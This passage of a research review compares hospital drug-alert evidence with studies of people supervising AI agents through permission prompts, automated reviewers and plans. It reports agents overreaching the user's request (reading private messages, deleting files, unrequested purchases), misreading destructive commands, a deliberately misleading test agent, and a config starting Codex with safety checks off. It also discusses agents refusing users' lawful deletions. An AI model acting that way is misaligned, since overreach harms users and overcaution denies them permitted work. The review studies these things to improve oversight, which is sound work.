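| Desired responses with the new alert | 57.2% (111 of 194) | 25% (114 of 464) |
| Desired responses in the control group | 13.5% (20 of 148) | 28% (154 of 560) |

Requiring a reason made no detectable difference. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the new alert as with the old one (95 percent confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). At the favourable end of that interval, the new alert would have raised desired responses from 28 to roughly 35 percent. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

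The two trials began within a week of each other, in August 2006, and presumably involved many of the same clinicians. But they tested different drugs and used different control groups, so they don't establish that a block works where a required reason fails. Clinicians may have been more willing to give up the antibiotic combination.

The two alerts also had very different requirements. To get past the near-block, a clinician needed one particular medical justification or a conversation with a colleague. A box that asks for a reason may accept almost anything. This could also explain why retyping worked so much better in the online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. Copying out "Miicr0s0ft" made people look at the suspicious name, whereas a doctor can type "aware" without reading the alert. If an agent asks a user why they want to delete the mail archive, the user can answer "need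 space" without having noticed the lease.

### What hard stops do elsewhere

Powers and colleagues found 32 studies of hard stops. At least 79 percent reported an improvement, both among those that measured clinicians' actions and among those that measured the results of care. Only four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, so few of them help in deciding whether to warn or refuse. In three of the four, hard stops worked better, including one in which blocking duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, the two worked equally well.

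No study in the review compared how often hard and soft stops led to harm. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, which quotes the review, also describes how clinicians got around hard stops they disliked. After one hospital made doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, some stopped using the note template. In another study, researchers suspected staff of entering false data to stay below the threshold for an alert. Many doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment form, even when this produced contradictory records.

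The cost model allowed for users who delete the folder by hand after the agent refuses. The hospital workarounds are worse, because they also corrupt the information that later decisions depend on. A user who learns that an agent won't delete anything labelled "family" might rename the folder, and the agent would then have less reason to warn them next time.

Hard stops seem to work better when the blocked action is usually unnecessary and a delay does little harm. *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that infects the bowel, causes only 10 to 20 percent of diarrhoea in hospital patients, and a very sensitive test can't distinguish infected patients from those who carry the bacterium harmlessly. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (2023) found that blocking unneeded tests reduced testing and recorded infections, with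 no reported harm from delays. Recorded infections may have fallen partly because there were fewer misleading positive tests.

### When doctors are right to override

The harm a block does depends on how often the people it stops are right. Hospitals have better evidence on this than browser makers do, because a reviewer can read the patient's chart after a clinician overrides a warning and judge whether the override was reasonable.

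*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overridden alerts. Across the studies, clinicians overrode 46.2 to 96.2 percent of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4 to 100 percent of those overrides appropriate. The type of alert explains some of the variation in appropriateness. In the studies that reported figures by type, reviewers judged at least 63 percent of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts and at most 57 percent for alerts about prescriptions for older patients.

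For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides that reviewers approved ranged from 0 to 95 percent, which suggests that the studies also applied different standards. In two of the studies, both covering 2009 to 2011, clinicians overrode about 60 percent of interaction alerts, but reviewers approved 12 percent of the overrides in one and 68.2 percent in the other. The override rates alone would not have shown this difference.

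The higher figure comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), which covered 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care. For every 100 alerts, clinicians abandoned the order after 40, overrode about 41 appropriately and overrode about 19 inappropriately. Even if they were right to abandon all 40 orders, they caught only 40 of the 59 that should have been stopped, or 68 percent. The real catch rate is probably lower, since some of the 40 abandoned orders may have been fine.

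Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but they were applying criteria their own team had written. Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm, but all five reported more adverse drug events after such overrides.

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. They most often said that they would monitor the patient (33 percent) or adjust the dose (27.1 percent). If they followed through, they were acting on the warning, even though their responses were logged as overrides. An agent's user might similarly want to reply, "Save the lease somewhere, then delete the rest," which is harder when the prompt offers only yes and no. A doctor who promises to monitor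 a patient may forget, but the agent can save the lease itself before it deletes anything.

### Fewer alerts, better reasons

Recent reviews report fairly positive results for prescribing alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. The proportion was lower among randomised trials (8 of 13) than among studies of other designs (50 of 56). Most of the studies failed the review's quality checks. For example, only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies accounted for seasonal changes. Bell and colleagues count the near-block trial as an improvement in prescribing but not in patient outcomes.

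*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found moderately strong evidence that these systems reduce medication errors but weak evidence that they prevent injuries. It couldn't estimate the net benefit because researchers had generally measured benefits and harms in different studies.

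Much of the newer work tries to show doctors fewer and better alerts. In a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, doctors saw alerts only for drug combinations that were dangerous in intensive care. Patients received 12 percent fewer of these combinations, and Bell and colleagues also credit the trial with shorter stays. In a pilot trial of alerts about errors in prescribing newer blood thinners, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024), 34.2 percent of alerts led to a changed order. Incomplete data caused false alerts in 16 of 243 cases, and an agent that could see only part of a user's files would have the same problem.

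Some hospitals now use machine learning to choose alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes MedAware, a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the hospital's older rules, it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times as relevant and caused more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably a rate per alert, in which case the total number of changes fell sharply. Suppose the old rules produced 10,000 alerts and doctors changed 5 percent of those orders, or 500. With 100 alerts and a rate of 40 percent, they would change only 40. The other 460 changes may have been unnecessary, or the filter may have missed real dangers. Sheba didn't assign the two systems at random, and comparing alerts alone can't show which explanation is right.

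Asking clinicians for written reasons has also had better results than the painkiller trial would suggest. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which asking clinicians to document a brief rationale for their decision, called "accountable justification", reduced unnecessary antibiotic use and opioid prescribing. Doctors may choose more carefully when they expect colleagues to read their reasons, which could explain the difference. If so, the effect may not carry over to someone deleting their own mail, since nobody else will read what they write.

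Gellad and colleagues are running a randomised trial across 181 primary care practices in the United States that requests written reasons only for high-risk patients. A model predicts each patient's risk of an opioid overdose, and alerts appear only for patients above a high threshold. Some practices see no alerts and some see a passive flag. The rest see the flag and a prompt to prescribe naloxone, which reverses overdoses. Doctors in this last group are also asked for a written reason when they start an opioid, order a high dose or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. If the doctor gives a reason, that request doesn't reappear for three months, but if the doctor dismisses it, it reappears at the next relevant visit.

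The researchers expect results by mid-2027. The trial will show whether the extra prompts change prescribing beyond the effect of the flag, but it can't separate the effect of the written reasons from that of the naloxone prompt, and it is too small to reliably detect a difference in overdoses. Evidence for the general approach is still thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that only single-site studies have shown the feasibility of tiered alerts, required justifications and filters that learn from prescribers' responses.

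### From the doctor to the agent's user

The near-block trial is the best evidence in this area that a refusal can stop many more actions than a warning and still hurt people who had good reason to go ahead. An agent's refusals could do the same. Suppose a thief takes a user's laptop, and the user tells an agent to erase it remotely. A cautious agent might refuse because the erasure is permanent and some of the files may exist nowhere else, but the delay would give the thief more time to read the files. The simplest version of the cost model set the value of refusal at zero, but here it would be well below zero.

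Warn-then-comply can cause the same kind of delay. If Strom was right about the distracted clinicians, the four patients waited because someone left a task unfinished, not because anyone decided against treatment. An agent that treats an unanswered prompt as a refusal will sometimes leave an urgent job undone because the user never saw the question. It should remind the user about the prompt and, in an urgent case such as a stolen laptop, try another way to reach them.

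The case for blocking a doctor is stronger than the case for blocking an agent's user, because the doctor takes risks on behalf of a patient. Mill's argument covers only people who choose to risk harm to themselves, so it doesn't entitle a doctor to endanger someone else. A hospital that blocks an order may be protecting a patient who never agreed to the risk, while an agent that refuses to delete a user's own archive overrules the only person likely to suffer much from the loss. Strom's example of a suitable hard stop was an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant patient. The closest equivalent for an agent is an action that could seriously hurt someone other than the user.

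When the software blocks doctors, they can also call the pharmacist, who can look at the case and release the drug. Most people who use an agent at home have no one like that to call, so after a mistaken refusal they have to do the job by hand or give up.

The override rates are harder to apply to AI agents. Doctors often know about a drug interaction before the alert appears, which makes many alerts redundant, whereas a good warning from an agent tells users something they have forgotten or never knew. Users also bear the loss themselves, and in the banking experiment people were more careful with their own passwords than with borrowed ones. These differences suggest that users would heed a specific warning more often than doctors heed alerts. However, users may be less careful in other ways because they lack a doctor's professional duties and colleagues who may notice a bad decision.

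## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Hospital alerts concern orders that doctors chose themselves, whereas people supervising an AI agent mostly have to judge steps the agent chose, often without having watched the work that led up to them. When researchers plant unwanted actions among these steps, people's catch rates range from about 5 to 76 percent.

### A dangerous command in a long session

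The lowest figures come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent. Claude Code used to ask most users to approve its commands one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these permission prompts with an automated reviewer on several subscription plans. The reviewer is a model that decides whether to run an action, block it or ask the user. The announcement includes an experiment that supports the change.

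Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89 percent). The testers stopped about 17 percent of commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same.

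Fatigue within the session explains few of the misses, though the decline looks like approval fatigue. If testers had caught 17 percent of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 and still missed 874. They may already have had a habit of approving, since Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts in ordinary work. The decline is also open to question because Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read each one.

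Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review command by command. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that the reviewer allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 and missed 110. If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the reviewer, the pair would have stopped 89.6 percent, hardly more than the reviewer alone. Testers caught about 5 percent of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

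The 13.6 percent figure warrants caution and a replication because Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to justify a decision it had already made. But the gap is too wide for modest bias alone to explain. Even if the testers' true rate were three times as high, they would still miss more than half of the commands.

The testers also had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. If a real stake halved their misses, as it did in the banking experiment, they would catch about 57 percent, slightly above the 54 percent at which asking becomes better than a refusal with no downside in the archive example. That is speculation, but the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than they are at work.

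The most important limit of Anthropic's result is that the prompt showed a command but stated no risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains that such prompts are hard to judge because they usually show the command and not its effect on the user's files. A short line such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that some products offer only "allow" and "deny", while Claude Code shows edits to a file as a comparison of the old and new text. Anthropic's result is strong evidence against relying on bare permission prompts, but much weaker evidence about an agent that has found a problem and describes it.

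The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, so the experiment doesn't show how much harmless work the automated reviewer, which scored 89 percent, would have blocked.

### Asking every time, asking sometimes and setting rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who work outside the software industry and are less likely than programmers to understand a shell command. The prompts were in plain language. The analysis covers 113 people in the United States, each of whom supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands in a session of about 11 minutes.

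The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant tried to phone the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, post publicly that the user was travelling, permanently delete an old work timesheet, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

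One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model had sorted the actions in advance, so eight ran automatically and the assistant asked about ten. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

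| | Approved every action | Automated review, then asked | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Most necessary actions went through in all three groups. The group that used rules was supposed to make decisions in advance, but people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the assistant was about to act. They then approved most of what it proposed. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, people had explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

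The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 necessary ones. None of the tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for it wouldn't have blocked any necessary actions. Even so, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't have known in advance what the tasks would require, so it was reasonable to leave the decision until later.

It is less clear why people who wrote rules approved so much more when asked. Some of the difference comes from who saw the prompts, since the people most opposed to an action had already chosen "never" for it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant read the private messages of a larger share of the rules group as a whole. In that group, 17 people approved the attempt and another 2 had an "allow" rule, so the assistant read the messages of 19 out of 35 people, or 54 percent, compared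 with 35 percent of people who were asked about every action and 43 percent of those with automated review. Writing a rule may make people feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

In automated review, the model flagged all seven overreach actions and three necessary ones. People then decided whether to allow them, and approved 46 percent of the overreach. If the model had blocked all ten actions, it would have stopped the overreach, but the user would have missed the ride to the airport. Anthropic's reviewer scored 89 percent partly because it blocks actions itself. The two experiments therefore agree more than their headline figures suggest, since in both the software flagged most of the unwanted actions and people let many of them through.

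Yan's assignment of people to groups was flawed. It was random at first, but Yan later recruited 19 more people only for the rules group, bringing it to 35 members and closer in size to the others. Among the 94 people from the original random sample, the rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved everything, with a confidence interval of 10 to 40 points. The difference in the full sample was 20 points, so the later recruitment doesn't seem to have produced the result. The difference between the rules group and the automated review group is less certain, because it lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

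A bigger problem is that approving overreach may not be a mistake. Someone who accepts $12 travel insurance may think it is a good idea. In each group, between 84 and 100 percent of people approved the call to the airport, which gives little reason to think they objected to it. Excluding the call, people who decided on every action blocked about 68 percent of the overreach instead of 60 percent.

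Yan's opening questionnaire provides a better standard. Before the simulated day, people said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first or never do them. The rules group later received 56 prompts about things they had said it should never do, and approved 24 of them. Measured against their earlier answers, they caught 57 percent. Some people may have changed their minds for good reason once they saw the details, so the 24 approvals may not all be errors.

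### What a fuller prompt adds

Yan's prompts included the action and the amount, recipient or data involved, but not the fact that the user had never asked for the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that included more of the background.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent then asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. But the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, so sending it would break the user's instruction, and nobody could tell that from the request alone.

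Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts:

- a short description of the action
- the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient
- the exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time
- a "ledger" with the same facts as the log version, arranged around the effect of the action

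The ledger showed the user's own words at the top. Next to the details of the pending action, a sentence or two described how the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and would now send it to the auditor. The ledger highlighted the relevant log entries, which people could open to check. It didn't label the action a violation, so people still had to compare the action's effect with the instruction.

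Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions in total.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

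The catch rate rose from 45 percent with the short description to about 76 percent with the ledger. Refusals of unsafe requests rose by 31 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by only 6, so people weren't simply refusing more often. Comprehension also improved.

Most of the gain came from adding facts, and the benefit of organising them is uncertain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly stronger. It saved about 5 seconds, and the interval just excludes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

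The archive example gives a rough idea of what the extra facts are worth. Given each prompt's catch rate, abandoned actions and reading time, asking with the short description would leave the user about $1.10 worse off per request than a costless refusal, while asking with the ledger would leave them about $1.60 better off. But if the benefit of the deletion stays at $5 and the expected loss is under about $1.30, the short description is better, because the ledger's extra protection is worth less than the added reading time and the harmless deletions people would give up.

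Fuller prompts also require more effort. Volunteers rated the workload at 43 out of 100 with the ledger and 27 with the short description. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose and turns the user into a maintainer of the AI.

The experiment's main weakness is that half of the requests were unsafe, so anyone who caught one or two would have learned to look for more. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the dominant risk when violations are rare, and they recommend varying how often violations occur. The statements in the ledger were also always correct. A real agent would sometimes get them wrong, and a confidently worded summary could then lead people to approve something they might have questioned if they had read the raw log.

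### What supervisors look at

If a prompt leaves out the important fact, people rarely go and find it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this on 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a harmful default setting or a confusingly worded question. Twenty-two people did half of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the rest, with the option to pause or stop it.

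People avoided the manipulation more often with Operator than alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, apparently including the four ties. Supervision may explain only part of the benefit, because Operator working alone avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five.

Those five tasks are the most relevant to confirmation prompts. When supervising the agent, 82 percent of participants avoided the manipulation in the task with the confusing question, and 80 percent did in the task with the harmful default. Only 50 percent avoided it when the manipulation was a demand for personal information, 33 percent when it was hidden information, and 25 percent when it was an unnecessary registration. Each figure comes from roughly 11 people watching a video, so the exact values mean little.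 But participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to, which suggests that many of them looked at the prompt and still didn't see the problem.

Participants tended to look only where the agent was working. Several checked only the product it had selected or the tab it had opened, and one realised afterwards that they would have chosen a different item. Many of the successes came from participants stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This protects people, but they also lose tasks they wanted done.

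Interrupting people makes them somewhat more likely to report a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people on everyday and professional tasks with an agent that the researchers had tampered with to mislead them. Among participants who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6 percent reported anything questionable. The rate was 20.0 percent among those who saw a constant reminder beside each answer, and 25.0 percent among those who got an alert that stopped their work when the output looked suspicious and required them to acknowledge it.

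The alert helped most when people could easily check the work. It raised the rate from 6 to 40 percent for a cover letter and from 10 to 50 percent for answers from a web search, but only from 8 to 15 percent for travel bookings, which take more effort to check. The alert therefore warned people of a possible problem, but they still had to find it themselves. Some who missed the problem trusted the agent more afterwards because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

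These comparisons are rough. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. They also asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, rather than giving them an action to stop.

A display that makes checking easier can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed errors when they had only the usual list and summary of an agent's steps. A new display, which organised the steps around the task's requirements, made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that a row of green checkmarks contributed to this, including those on requirements the agent hadn't met. People can also become overconfident when they expect too much of the agent. In the first study by Zhou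 and colleagues, participants missed three of the errors because they thought the agent would correct itself later.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured confidence directly. They gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills a coding agent and six tasks each. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the checks that participants could run. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. If an agent asked "Have you checked this?", a yes would therefore be very weak evidence that the code had no defects.

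Alertness may also wear off quickly. In some other tasks, the code visibly failed its checks. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is only weak evidence, because the second figure comes from six people and seeing a failure earlier in the session made no difference on average. It would fit with Anthropic's study, in which testers saw a long series of harmless prompts before the dangerous one.

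### Why the catch rates differ so much

The table compares the experiments that gave people a specific action to approve or reject.

| Who decided, and when | What they saw | Unwanted actions among the prompts | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding testers, early in a session | Bare command | One planted per session | About 17% |
| Coding testers, after 50 or more prompts | Bare command | One planted per session | About 5% |
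| People outside software, every action | Plain sentence | 39% | 59.6% |
| People outside software, after automated review | Plain sentence | 70% | 53.9% |
| People outside software, under their own "ask" rules | Plain sentence | 52% | 33.2% |
| Volunteers, short prompt | Short description | 50% | 45.0% |
| Volunteers, ledger | Instruction, effect and evidence | 50% | 75.8% |

The experiments in the table differ in too many ways to show why their catch rates differ. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative, and the best of them concerns wording. Hossain and colleagues assigned people to prompts with different content but kept the requests the same, and the catch rate differed by 31 points. Wording alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's low catch rate, though. Anthropic's prompts and the short description in the volunteers' experiment both left out the decisive fact,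 yet the catch rate was 45 percent with the short description and 17 percent among Anthropic's testers, even when they were fresh.

The rest of this gap is probably due to how often something goes wrong. The testers had no reason to expect trouble, while the volunteers met it in every other request. But people don't always become more careful as unwanted actions become more common. In Yan's experiment, the people with automated review saw the highest proportion of overreach but caught slightly less of it than those who decided on everything.

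The experiments also define an unwanted action differently. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, the unsafe requests in the volunteers' experiment broke a user's instruction, and Yan's overreach was something nobody had requested. Yan's catch rates therefore look lower than they really are, because some participants sincerely approved of the extra actions. Sincere approval can't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly, since hardly anyone would knowingly run a dangerous command.

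Session length matters less than it might seem to when comparing these studies, because Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions and the volunteers made 12, and Anthropic's testers were still at their best at that stage. The pace varied, however. People who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each one, while the volunteers took 16 seconds with the shortest prompt and more than 30 with the ledger.

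None of these experiments put the participants' own money or files at risk, so they provide little evidence about the effect of stakes. Differences between Yan's actions suggest that people respond more to the kind of harm than to its size. Among those who approved every action, 21 percent let the assistant post publicly about the trip, about 35 percent let it buy the $12 insurance, and 32 percent let it buy the $25 lounge pass. About 35 percent let it permanently delete the work timesheet, the action most like deleting an old mail archive.

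Expertise helps in only some tasks. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no difference. In the experiment with the tampered agent, people with technical expertise noticed problems slightly less often than others, 6.8 percent compared with 9.6 percent among those who saw only the notice at the start. Li and colleagues think the experts judged the quality of the work and assumed the process behind it was sound.

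### A rare warning about the user's own order

All of these experiments test whether people notice that an agent has done something other than what they wanted, and none tests whether a warning helps people see the risk in their own instructions.

No experiment has given people a rare, specific warning about a lawful choice of their own and followed them for weeks. Hossain and colleagues used the most similar prompts, and the three-week study of app permissions by Vance and colleagues was closest in length. But participants in both studies judged requests under rules someone else had set.

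An experiment could have people use an agent on their real files for two months. When a deletion looked risky, the agent would show either a plain question, such as "Delete the archive?", or a warning that named the lease. The researchers would randomly assign each person one version for the whole period. They would keep a copy of everything deleted and ask a month later which items people wanted back. They would also ask people who had cancelled a deletion whether they were glad they had. The answers would give the catch rate and show how many deletions people regretted abandoning.

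Such a study would have to be large, because deletions that the user would regret are rare. Each group would need about 97 regrettable deletions to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 40 and 60 percent. If people got one prompt a week for eight weeks, and 2 percent of the deletions were regrettable, that would take about 600 people per group. Participants would also have to agree to the copies, since the files are private. Knowing that a copy exists could make them less careful, which would make the measured catch rate too low.

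## Records from agents in use: approval rates and incidents

People who use agents in everyday life risk their own files and money, unlike the participants in those experiments. The companies that make the agents can log how these users respond to confirmation prompts. The logs are large, but they rarely show which actions a user would have wanted to stop.

### What a high approval rate means

In March 2026, users of Claude Code accepted 93 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August, Anthropic reported a rate of 97 percent. It acknowledged that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

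The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention to the prompts. If ten of 1,000 prompts were for unwanted commands, an attentive user who refused only those ten would still approve 99 percent.

Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, approve actions about as often as human users do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves about 99 percent of the actions it checks. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, blocks about 4 percent. Claude Code's users refuse 3 percent, which is between the two. The comparison is loose because each product sends different actions for approval. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention,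 because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted.

Fatigue could explain why refusals fell from 7 to 3 percent between March and August, but so could better models that propose fewer bad commands. The people answering prompts may also have changed, since some users had moved to automated review by then. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a program stopped asking users after fifty approvals, it could permanently remove the prompts for someone who had said yes only because they were tired one afternoon.

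### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Claude Code can also present a plan for a task and wait for approval before starting. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans, 13 times the refusal rate for permission prompts. This suggests that agents might get more considered answers by asking fewer, larger questions.

A plan might get more attention than a permission prompt for several reasons. It usually arrives soon after the user has described the task, while they are still thinking about it. It is written in ordinary language and describes the general approach, which users tend to have opinions about. Rejecting it wastes little effort because the agent hasn't done the work yet. And many of the people who see plans probably wanted to review one, whereas permission prompts interrupt people who wanted to get on with the job.

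People who use coding agents often object to what the agent does. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, with Claude Code accounting for about 69 percent of the data. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, and in another 45.7 percent they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model classified the turns, and the developers were early adopters, so the figures may not apply to everyone. But people who object this often are unlikely to approve nearly every command out of general deference. They probably approve commands because they have little basis for judging a line of shell code, whereas they can see when a result is wrong.

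Most of the rejected plans probably weren't dangerous. A user may reject a plan because it changes too many files or uses an unfamiliar tool. The 39 percent figure therefore suggests that plans help users check whether the agent has understood them, but it doesn't measure what share of harmful actions users catch.

Plans can also leave out the detail that causes the harm. Anthropic gives two examples adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (unused copies of a software project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Plans that read "delete old branches" or "cancel the job" would have looked fine. The agent would still need to ask again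 after finding the exact target and before taking an irreversible step.

### How users avoid prompts

Many users arrange to see fewer prompts or none. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 percent had a rule allowing every shell command and another 43 percent had one allowing any command run through a programming language such as Python, which is almost as broad. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Otherwise, about half did.

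Users began 25 percent of interactive sessions with permission prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97 percent approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let it run any command beginning with "python" without a confirmation prompt. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with safety checks turned off.

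These users aren't necessarily careless. Anthropic estimates that prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. At the 20 cents per prompt assumed in the archive example, 100 prompts cost a developer $20 a day. With a catch rate of 13.6 percent, the prompts would save more than they cost only if the unwanted commands among them would do more than about $147 of damage a day if none were caught. Few developers are likely to face losses that large every day. But switching off the routine prompts also removes the rare prompt that could prevent serious damage, much as switching off Safe Browsing removes every later malware warning.

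Other people may never get a prompt. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 41 open-source programs that can run them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. Under default settings, nothing enforced human approval in 74.9 percent of the pairs, or in 60.7 percent counting only the 25 programs that were applications. Whether the user got a prompt depended mostly on the program running the agent, not on the tool. The figures don't show how many people are affected, because a program with few users counts as much as a popular one.

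### From approving actions to interrupting them

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with around 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent.

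Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that interpretation, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interrupting is also the main way left to reject an action once a user has switched prompts off. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because they found it slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Neither reason necessarily means the user was preventing harm.

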